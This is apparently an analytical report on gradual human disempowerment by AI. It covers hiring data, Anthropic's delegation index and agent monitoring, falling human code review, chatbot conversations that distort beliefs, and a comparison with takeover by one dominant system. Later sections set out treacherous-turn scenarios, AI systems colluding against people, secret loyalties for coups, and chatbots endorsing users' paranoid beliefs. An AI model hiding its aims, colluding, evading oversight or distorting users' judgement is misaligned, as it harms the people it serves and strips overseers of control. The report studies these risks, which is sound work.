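Few firms report cutting jobs because of AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found such cuts in 2 per cent of firms, and two thirds of the firms that used AI did so only to help people with their tasks. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 84 per cent of owners who used AI reported no change in their workforce, 6 per cent had cut jobs and 5 per cent had added jobs.

The working paper also found that job cuts were more common at firms that had spread AI over more functions and invested more in it. After allowing for these differences, it found no significant link between employees' own use of AI and job cuts. This is consistent with firms replacing people by reorganising around AI, as they do in the production web, rather than simply by giving staff a chatbot. But it is only a correlation, and a firm that already wanted to shrink might also be quicker to invest in AI.

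Owners who report job cuts may overlook the people they never hired, which payroll records can show better. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. It finds no widespread displacement, but employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The paper finds no comparable gap for experienced workers.

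The 19 per cent figure combines losses in one group with growth in the other, so it should not be read as a fall in jobs. For every 100 young workers in each group in November 2022, the more exposed occupations had about 89 by June 2026 and the less exposed had about 110, and 89 is 19 per cent less than 110.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the latest revision, that the gap was 15 per cent a year earlier. The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more young people leaving. It is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and in work that relies on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. Where AI mostly assists workers, employment is flat or rising. Base pay has changed much less than employment.

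They do not claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. It persists when they exclude technology firms, and when they account for interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the divergence began before AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. Iscenko and Millet (2026), replying to an earlier version that reported a 16 per cent decline, accept that young workers in these fields are struggling but argue that blaming AI is a mistake.

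The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in hiring to AI. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain, starting in 2022. ChatGPT was released at the end of that November, and a year later only 3 to 5 per cent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. Employers could have cut back on hiring because they expected AI to do the work later (anticipatory disinvestment), but a decline that began before many firms used AI could also have had another cause.

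If AI is the cause, firms may later lack experienced people to check the software's work, as with the accountants in the earlier example.

### Decisions delegated

*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, provides one of the few direct measures of delegation to AI. It introduced an index of how much of the company's own AI research and development its model Claude carries out. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels in between. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

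By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

Claude also produced the ratings. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's internal records, including Slack messages, and sorted them into a hierarchy whose lowest level has 378 narrow categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

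A model could overestimate what another copy of itself had contributed. It could also miss human work that left no written trace, such as a short whiteboard session that settled how to run an experiment. Asking staff instead may be no better. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately. Outsiders could resolve some of this doubt by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's answers. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data and have them monitor these measures.

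The jump from under 1 to 26 per cent may also exaggerate the change, and it does not mean that Claude contributed 26 times as much. If a quarter of the tasks were just short of AL4 in February, a modest improvement in the model could have raised them all to that level.

"Leads" also does not mean that Claude decides what the company does. A researcher might ask it to test whether a change makes training faster. She chooses the question and can reject the answer, but Claude chooses which experiments to run and which odd results to leave out. How much she has delegated depends on whether she checks those choices, which the index does not record.

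Software developers outside the AI companies have begun to let AI make some decisions about what deserves their attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 25 per cent had used AI to decide which changes within a piece of code to focus on. Between 39 and 46 per cent had used it to write review comments with a person involved, and between 13 and 23 per cent had let it comment autonomously. Most still checked AI comments on the code they reviewed, at least some of the time.

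### Human review under pressure

Software companies keep unusually good records of human oversight. To change a program, a developer submits a *pull request*, which a colleague can review before the change takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year.

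The company reached that point in ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI may not have caused all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared developers before and after they adopted AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. By the end of the period, about 90 per cent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written work.

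Total volume grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the volume per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half.

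Applying these shares to a baseline of 1,000 pull requests shows what happened to the total amount of human attention.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| **Pull requests** | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| **With a written human comment** | 390 | about 650 |
| **With any human review** | 890 | about 2,110 |
| **With no human review** | 110 | about 990 |

People reviewed more than before, but nine times as many changes went through without review. A manager who counted only reviews would have concluded that oversight had increased.

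The quality of the software did not obviously suffer. Developers had to undo a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and those who submitted AI-written code were not noticeably more likely to follow it with a fix. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and provide little information about how easy the code will be to maintain. Some changes need no comment, so a reviewer who approves one silently may still have checked it.

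The company could also still overrule its software. At its new volume, people would have to do about 31 per cent more reviews to return to the old rate, which is expensive but possible. The result may not be typical, since this was one company, with enthusiastic managers and no limits on how much its developers could spend on AI.

Public code shows a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects by 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8 percentage points lower. The review rate was below 30 per cent for "fleet operators", developers who run many AI agents.

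However, the 8-point gap disappeared when each contributor had equal weight. This suggests that a few very prolific people caused it, and that reviewers were not generally more lenient with AI-written code. The fleet operators' code had also received less review than other contributors' in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, though the rate then was about 50 per cent.

Companies have a reason to let human review decline further. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, so each hour of review now delays more work than it used to.

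Anthropic relies on software for much of its supervision of AI agents. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Another system examined the agents' records afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week for more automated checks, and sent about 50 to people.

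Business Today reports that one or two records per 1,000 were flagged. If both figures refer to the same records, people saw one record in every one to two million this way. Researchers saw much more in their ordinary work because they supervise the agents they use. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor was lenient. Either way, it measures how often software, rather than people, stopped the agents.

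### Disempowerment in conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, the study closest to this subject in name, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and another of the four researchers, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The study mostly concerns people delegating personal judgements and decisions, rather than companies delegating theirs.

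Sharma and colleagues define people as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into caring less about it, or write a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill does not count by itself, so a driver who has GPS is not disempowered by no longer being able to navigate by the stars.

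It is rarely possible to tell someone's values from a conversation, so the study mainly measures the *potential* for each kind of harm. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. A more capable Claude model rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability. Claude then grouped and summarised the conversations so that researchers could study patterns without reading private messages.

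| | Moderate or severe potential | Severe potential | Signs that harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Distorted beliefs** | about 0.5% | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| **Distorted value judgements** | about 0.5% | 0.01% to 0.076% | none found |
| **Distorted actions** | about 0.9% | 0.01% to 0.076% | 0.018% |

The first column is an estimate based on the number of conversations that Sharma and colleagues grouped, assuming they grouped every moderate or severe case. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. At Claude's rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

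About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In the worst cases, Claude told users they were right that intelligence agencies were stalking them, or declared their partners abusive. It also wrote romantic messages that people seem to have sent word for word. Some regretted it immediately, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had acted on a false belief still believed it afterwards.

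In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations with signs that someone had adopted a false belief, but those with signs of distorted actions or value judgements scored well below average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a model that Anthropic trains to predict which answers people prefer. Choosing answers by its scores did not much change how common disempowering replies were. Because users often liked conversations with disempowerment potential, a company that made its chatbot less willing to pass judgement on a user's husband might lose customers to one that did not.

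Moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June. Part of the rise may come from changes in who gives ratings and why. Suppose 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 300 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100, the disempowering share rises from 5 to 6.25 per cent, even though the number of disempowering conversations is unchanged. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations from the effect of new models.

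The ratings are approximate. Over 95 per cent of the main rating model's judgements were within one level of a human's, but that is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would pass it for every conversation except the severe ones. The model also made some clear errors, such as flagging users who made Claude call *them* "Master". On the other hand, the study could detect harm only if it surfaced in the same conversation, so it would miss anyone who regretted a decision a month later and never told Claude. Other companies' chatbots may have quite different rates.

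### One person's judgement and everyone's control

A man who leaves his wife because a chatbot called her a narcissist may have suffered a serious harm, but he still has his salary, his savings and his vote, and his employer needs him as much as before. The dispatcher could lose her job and any say over the company without ever having used a chatbot, even though she understands exactly what is happening to her and acts on her values every day. She would not meet the definition of disempowerment in *Who's in Charge?*, because Sharma and colleagues deliberately leave out cases where people see clearly but the world doesn't go the way they want.

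Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If those teams win business while their human members approve whatever the AI suggests, important work could drift away from what people value even though a person is nominally responsible for it.

Adding up bad conversations would still be a poor way to measure collective control, which depends on whether errors in different conversations point the same way. Nobody can see that by rating conversations one at a time. Suppose ten million voters each have one conversation with a chatbot. At the rate in the study, about 7,600 of the conversations would have severe potential to distort beliefs. But those beliefs would be about unrelated things, such as a neighbour's plot or a divine mission, so the effects on an election might largely cancel out. Suppose instead that the chatbot has a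 slight political slant that changes one vote in 100, always in the same direction. That would move 100,000 votes, although a rater might find nothing worse than "mild" in any single conversation.

### Measurements that are still missing

None of these studies counts how often people overrule AI systems, one of the warning signs that Moon and Boudreaux proposed. The closest measure is the share of pull requests that were never merged at the company in He and colleagues' study, which rose from 9 to 15 per cent. That could mean people rejected more of what AI wrote, but developers also abandon their own changes. A useful count would record who stopped each decision and why.

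Spending without human approval is another gap in the measurements. The relevant figure is spending where software chose the supplier, the price or the amount, because direct debits and automatic stock orders have moved money without anyone's approval for decades, on terms that people set. If a company spends $100 million a year and software makes those choices for $2 million of it, people still direct the company's money. If software makes them for $60 million, people might not, depending on whether anyone could cancel the orders afterwards. The same figure for pension funds and government departments would help to show how much capital people own but no longer direct.

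It would also help to know whether people could manage without the software. The freight company could run one depot by hand for a day each year, as hospitals test their backup generators, and record how many loads arrived on time. A steady decline in that number would be a better sign of lost control than any adoption figure.

Almost all the evidence on oversight comes from programming, where every change leaves a record, but benefit offices, courts and ministries matter more for political control. The Census Bureau could add a question about purchases to a survey that already reaches 200,000 businesses every fortnight. Many firms might not know the answer, since 74 per cent of the AI-using owners in the Goldman Sachs survey had no formal policy on how employees use AI.

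Such counts are most useful if they begin early. He and his colleagues could measure the decline in human review only because the company had kept records since January 2024, before most of its developers used AI. A benefits office that starts counting in 2030 will not be able to find out how often its staff overruled the software in 2026.

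## How does this compare with a takeover by one highly capable system?

Most writing on AI risk describes the danger of a single system that plans to take over. Counting how often people overrule AI systems would do little to reveal this danger, because such a system might give its supervisors no reason to overrule it until it was strong enough to ignore them.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces the worry about takeover by one highly capable system from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 through Alan Turing to the mathematician Irving Good, who wrote about "ultraintelligent machines" in the 1960s. Kasirzadeh credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, with starting the modern discussion and Bostrom with making it systematic.

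### Why one system might come out far ahead

Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, and so on. The speed would depend on whether research gets harder faster than the researchers get better. Suppose the first doubling of a system's ability takes 12 months. Ten doublings would take just under two years if each took half as long as the one before, but ten years if harder problems kept each one at 12 months.

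Suppose a rival follows the same path six months later. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, it is about 250 times as capable as the rival in the first case, but only 1.4 times as capable in the second. Ability has no natural unit here, and a system that is 250 times better at research may not be 250 times stronger in a war. But the example shows why people who expect rapid self-improvement also expect one winner with a decisive strategic advantage.

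People still take part in the loop, even in the about a quarter of Anthropic's research that Claude leads. That share doesn't show whether improvements are getting harder to find.

To explain why the winner would be dangerous, Bostrom argues that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal (the *orthogonality thesis*). He also argues that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources (*instrumental convergence*). In his best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they might switch it off and because it can use their atoms. Kasirzadeh cites a similar example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine takes the Earth's resources to build computers that can prove a mathematical conjecture.

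A single highly capable system would have reason to hide its aims while people could still correct it. Bostrom called the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". This resembles Christiano's account of influence-seeking systems, except that a dominant system doesn't have to wait for a crisis or for other systems to fail. Yudkowsky argues that engineers usually learn from their failures, but a failure with superintelligence might leave nobody to learn from it.

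*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in 2025, presents the argument as a dated story. An American company uses its models to speed up its research. One model develops aims that the company didn't intend and designs its successor to serve them. In the worse of the two endings, the company and the government carry on because they fear losing to China. The AI makes itself indispensable, waits until robots can run the economy, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

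Chin observes that arguments for sudden takeover seldom spell out the physical steps. Yudkowsky usually answers that a beginner can't predict a chess champion's moves but can predict who will win. That is a fair answer if the system is that far ahead, which depends on the argument about self-improvement. The argument about goals also has gaps. The orthogonality thesis implies that harmful goals are possible, not that training will produce them. A system that finishes each job and stops, like one of Drexler's services, also has little use for power.

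### The two dangers side by side

| | One dominant system | Many systems of intermediate capability |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability required** | Enough to overpower everyone else | Enough to replace people at most work |
| **Must a system be misaligned?** | Yes, unless people use it to seize power | No, though misalignment makes it worse |
| **Speed** | Weeks or months once the takeover begins | Years or decades, perhaps with a sudden breakdown at the end |
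| **Warning** | Possibly none | Many signs, each easy to dismiss |
| **Who could stop it?** | Its developer or a government, before it escapes control | Many firms, voters and governments acting together |
| **Reversibility** | Almost none | Possible but increasingly costly, until people lose control of enforcement |
| **What would help most?** | Better alignment and limits on the most capable systems | Agreements between competitors, and protection for people's income, property and votes |

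**Capability.** A system could dominate without being good at everything. In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage), one reader distinguished a "broad" advantage across many capabilities from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important skill. A system that could break into any computer might dominate the world even if it couldn't do ordinary physical work, such as repairing a roof. A system that people can't get rid of isn't necessarily dominant, either. *The Problem* cites an Anthropic danger threshold for AI that can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely. Such a system might resemble a criminal network that the police can't eradicate but that doesn't govern the country.

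Disempowerment by many systems requires broad deployment, because AI has to do the work of dispatchers, officials, soldiers and maintenance engineers, and firms need time to adopt the technology. According to *What failure looks like*, broad deployment becomes less likely the faster AI progresses, and with fast enough progress the same problems would arise inside an AI laboratory instead of across society. Low adoption figures are therefore some reassurance about gradual disempowerment but almost none about a sudden takeover, since a company could build a dominant system while most businesses were still using AI only for minor tasks.

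A takeover by one system requires that system to be misaligned, with aims of its own, because if it did exactly what its developer wanted, the developer would be in charge. The tax firms that replaced their accountants needed only obedient software and customers who wanted cheaper returns. Better alignment could therefore remove most of the danger from a single dominant system but, if Critch is right, leave much of the danger from many systems.

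**Speed and warning.** Chin compares sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 per cent of the vote in March, up from 36 per cent in 1970, which suggested that his position was improving. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him, and the dictatorship that followed lasted 17 years. Chile did get a warning when part of the army attempted a coup in June, but such a warning is of little use to people who depend on the institution it concerns.

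With many systems, people would have plenty of time and information, but no single event to settle whether they were losing control.

One company can decide not to train a dangerous model, whereas no company can stop an economy from automating. This difference shrinks as the number of developers grows. If five developers could each build a dominant system, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all five would hold back is 59 per cent. Preventing a takeover by a single system would then also require coordination, though among five companies rather than millions.

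**Reversibility.** Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish acute catastrophe from permanent disempowerment. In the first, harm spreads, attempts to intervene fail and civilisation can't recover. In the second, authority passes to AI, people's influence erodes and the means of restoring it disappear. They insist that each step needs its own evidence. Forecasters have to explain why nobody would survive anywhere if they predict extinction, or why nobody could ever undo the change if they predict gradual disempowerment. A dominant system might also keep people alive and comfortable, and the outcome would then be much like that of gradual disempowerment.

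Kasirzadeh suggests central controls for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring and emergency plans. For risks that build up across society, she prefers a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do. *AI 2040*, a later proposal by Kokotajlo and colleagues, takes the central approach. In an interview with Kokotajlo, Lawfare described it as a plan to delay superintelligence by getting the United States and China to be extremely open about their AI research. Like the shorter delays of 2026, it wouldn't stop firms from replacing people with existing systems.

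### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh distinguishes the two dangers somewhat differently. A *decisive* risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An *accumulative* risk builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse. She compares the second to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions of greenhouse gas add up to a significant total.

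By her account, a decisive catastrophe comes from one superintelligent system that can affect nearly everything at once. Each resource it gains makes it better at gaining more, and nothing checks it. She describes an accumulative catastrophe as starting with many AI systems that each disrupt a few parts of society. Their effects reinforce one another, and society gradually loses its ability to correct itself.

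Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1 per cent of people control more than 70 per cent of global wealth. Fabricated news has made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has made people afraid to speak. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, distrustful governments fail to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

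Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or failing to recover. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic does show that a local problem can become global in weeks. But societies recovered, partly because the same connections let them share vaccines and knowledge, so it is weak evidence that a collapse could be permanent.

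Her accumulative risk also differs from the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Her scenario ends in blackouts and war, which nobody could overlook. Gradual disempowerment could end with the power still on and the economy growing, which would make it harder to resist. The two could still combine, since a society whose people had lost the skills to run it would recover less easily from a blackout.

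### Can slow progress produce a winner?

Rapid self-improvement may not be necessary for one actor to dominate. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times as fast. He still thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that one project would gain the ability to take over the world.

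His argument begins with military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, when iron-hulled steamships could defeat them. He borrows the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher wins about 90 per cent of the time, and guesses that the Germany of 1939 was about 400 points stronger than the entire world of 1910. If a 30-year lead was enough to conquer the world then, a lead of four months to three years should be enough when everything happens 10 to 100 times faster.

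The thought experiment overstates Germany's advantage, because its army relied on trade and supplies that the world of 1910 couldn't have provided. The main question is how a project could get so far ahead when others are also innovating, and Kokotajlo's answer was secrecy. Each project can use all the public discoveries plus its own secret ones, so the one with the most secrets leads even if the rest of the world discovers more in total. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology secret, but a company has far fewer people to watch than a country does. Even with spies inside the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union took four years longer than the United States to build its first bomb.

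In January 2021, *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew a central part of the original post's argument. That argument treated a lead measured in discoveries as if it were a lead measured in time, which shrinks when progress speeds up. Suppose a company has 30 secret discoveries and its rival makes ten a year, so the company is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster, the rival makes 100 a year and can match the same 30 in less than four months.

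Suppose also that world domination used to require a 30-year lead, or 300 secret discoveries. When progress is ten times faster, the same 300 discoveries amount to a three-year lead. Faster progress has shortened both the lead the company needs and the lead it has, so the company is no closer to world domination.

The company can still reach the threshold by making a large share of all discoveries. At 100 times the old speed, the field might make 1,000 a year. A company that makes 30 per cent of them and keeps them secret adds 300 a year to its lead and passes the threshold in under a year, while one that makes 3 per cent needs nine years. Kokotajlo still thinks that 30 per cent of the important research in one corporation, at the start of a transition lasting several years, would probably be enough.

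Much then depends on whether companies can keep secrets. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in a later interview that security experts at major AI companies assume the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those companies. If so, his revised argument is weaker too, at least regarding the lead over China.

### Who is ahead in 2026?

No developer has stayed ahead for long in recent years. OpenAI's GPT-4 led Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, a combined measure of how well language models perform, for about a year. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and the lead has since changed hands 17 times. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported these findings in July.

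Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that the best openly available models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from three months in Epoch's analysis of October 2025. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, so many organisations have access to nearly the best AI.

This is good evidence against a runaway leader among released models, but weaker evidence about the models companies keep internal. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were copies of an internal OpenAI model. A developer that expected to dominate might stop releasing its best systems, as Kokotajlo predicted in 2019, writing that leading companies would "go quiet". The index would then show a close race even if that developer were far ahead.

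A short lead could also be enough if self-improvement were fast. In the example of accelerating doublings, the leader would end up more than 60 times as capable as a rival only seven weeks behind, if the rival could not copy its discoveries. The 2026 figures cover a period when people still do much of the research, and the pattern might not hold once research is fully automated.

Computing power matters as well as model quality. If two companies have equally good models, but one can run 30 million copies and the other three million, the first can do ten times as much work, a difference that capability indexes don't measure. Computing power should also be a more durable advantage than a clever idea, which a spy can copy. Jedlička notes that a handful of very large technology companies control leading AI research. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that if one to five companies each ran a million copies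 of their one to three best systems, about ten "minds" would decide almost everything. That world would still be multipolar, but ten parties can reach a deal much more easily than ten thousand.

### How long could a multipolar world last?

A multipolar world could end permanently the first time anyone gains and uses a decisive advantage, so even a small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of this happening is 5 per cent each year, the chance that it has not happened after 50 years is about 8 per cent. At 0.5 per cent a year, it is 78 per cent. If the yearly chance starts at 5 per cent and halves every decade, a multipolar world has about a 36 per cent chance of lasting indefinitely. Nobody knows the real figures, but the example shows that the most dangerous period would have to end at some point for a multipolar world to last.

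The change might also be hard to undo. Human empires have broken up when rulers died, heirs quarrelled or generals rebelled. An AI system doesn't age, and it could replace its generals with copies of itself. That would remove the usual reasons dominant powers fall, though copies given different jobs might eventually disagree.

Other actors have strong reasons to unite against a leader. Suppose the leading company or country has 40 units of power and its five rivals have 12 each. Together the rivals have 60, enough to restrain it. But if the leader persuades one to change sides, it has 52 against 48. A coalition therefore lasts only if its members trust one another more than they fear or envy the leader.

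Kokotajlo doubted that coalitions to share AI research would work well, because the research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face. He also pointed out that a coalition strong enough to win would itself have a decisive advantage. Its members might use that advantage better than a single company would, but the world would no longer be multipolar.

Several countries have had nuclear weapons for over 70 years, and none has conquered the others. A state that fell far behind in AI could still threaten to destroy the leader's cities, so a dominant system would have to disable that state's missiles or persuade its government not to use them. Nuclear deterrence therefore makes a takeover by one system considerably harder, but it does not prevent each state from handing its own economy and government to AI.

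Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as saying that a major power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress sped up. Christiano doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company doesn't have to fight the American government if it can take over the government by lobbying, activism and some trickery. He usually imagined that AI systems would already have taken over the company.

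### When one danger turns into the other

Dominance is relative, so an AI system could become dominant without improving. To take over a country today, it would have to defeat or persuade soldiers, officials, bankers and engineers. If software from three suppliers did all their work, the system would have to compromise only three programs. Each institution that hands its work to AI lowers the capability a takeover requires. Gradual disempowerment could therefore make a sudden takeover easier, even if nobody intended it to.

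A small group of people with obedient AI could also take over. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar analysed this possibility in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A head of state could replace officials and soldiers with systems loyal to him personally. The people who build an AI system could give it a secret loyalty that it keeps when the army or the police adopt it. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

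These methods work because they reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. If a coup needs 1,000 participants and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody exposes it is about 1 in 23,000. With only ten participants, that chance is 90 per cent. When soldiers in Bangladesh would not fire on protesters, it mattered because the government had no other soldiers.

In a coup of this sort, no AI system has to disobey its user. Intent alignment would make the plotters' systems more reliable, so it could make a coup easier even while reducing the risk of an AI takeover. Some people would remain in control afterwards, though everyone else would be as powerless as under a dominant AI system. The new rulers might not stay in control for long, because they would have dismissed the officials and soldiers who could have helped them if their AI systems stopped obeying.

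Several systems could also become one by agreement. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, the most advanced American and Chinese systems make a deal and jointly design a successor that serves them both, while the two governments believe they have signed a peace treaty. This outcome depends on two rival systems cooperating against people, although the story is usually read as a warning about a single superintelligence.

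Kokotajlo had already moved in this direction in his 2021 review, where he wrote that the most plausible catastrophe was perhaps a version of the second story in *What failure looks like*. In the comments he described it as a coup or revolution in which powerful AI systems decide it is time to form a new coalition and take charge. Such a coalition would count as a dominant system, even if its members had recently been competitors.

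### How likely do researchers think each scenario is?

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (June 2021) was an early attempt to find out how likely specialists considered these scenarios. The survey went to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance in August 2020, and 75 replied. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category.

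Of the five scenarios, one was a single hostile system that quickly becomes capable of world domination, two came from the two parts of *What failure looks like*, and the remaining two were war and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other" was 20 per cent.

Individual answers varied widely, even though the medians were similar. For the single-system scenario, a quarter of the answers were 5 per cent or lower and a quarter were 20 per cent or higher. Every scenario received 70 per cent or more from at least one respondent. Respondents were also unsure of their answers, with a median confidence of 2 on a scale from 0 (random answers) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die).

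About 69 per cent of the researchers had lowered their probability for the single-system scenario since they began working in the field. They may have done so only because they had heard of more alternatives, since the probabilities had to add up to 100 per cent. The researchers also worked in a small field whose members read one another's posts, and nearly half of those invited didn't reply.

Readers also found a problem with the survey's definition of a catastrophe "due to AI", which covered any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI would have avoided. A nuclear war in 2050 would count if an aligned AI system could have prevented it, so the survey mixed the dangers of too much AI with those of too little. The respondents also answered more than six years ago, before ChatGPT existed and before Kulveit and colleagues had described gradual disempowerment, so their views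 are mainly of historical interest.

Individual estimates often combine the two dangers. *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) breaks the problem into six claims, from people being able to build capable, planning systems by 2070 to some of these systems seeking power and permanently disempowering nearly everyone. Carlsmith put the chance that all six are true at about 5 per cent, then raised it to over 10 per cent in May 2022. His argument concerns the power that the systems gain in aggregate, and he gave less weight than earlier writers to one actor dominating the world. The estimate therefore covers both a single system that takes over and many that do so between them. But it requires systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so it leaves out a production web run by obedient machines.

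## What could keep people in control?

Making AI systems more obedient would not stop a production web in which every machine already obeys its owner. Kulveit and colleagues suggest four kinds of remedy for that danger. Governments could measure how much influence people are losing, limit how much AI systems gain, and give people better ways to use the influence they still have. Researchers could also work out how to keep an entire economy or state serving people once it no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues call this "ecosystem alignment" and think it will need fundamental research.

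*Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) says that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping gradual disempowerment. According to the paper, limits on AI would probably be mostly stopgaps, because a limit that costs companies money also gives them a reason to get round it. 80,000 Hours also says it is unclear which interventions would work best. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even within the armed forces, the problem needs a clear definition and more exploratory research.

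Sahoo's *Memetic Capture* offers one of the more detailed later plans, but it covers only culture. It proposes an index of human influence that would combine the share of widely seen works made by people, the share of decisions about distributing them made by people, how much people dealt with one another rather than with AI, and how varied the results were. Permanent assemblies of citizens chosen by lot would set binding priorities for AI products. Regulators would turn these priorities into standards, and countries would recognise one another's standards, so companies that complied would gain a larger market. The assemblies would work on an 18-month cycle, so new types of product would need permission before release.

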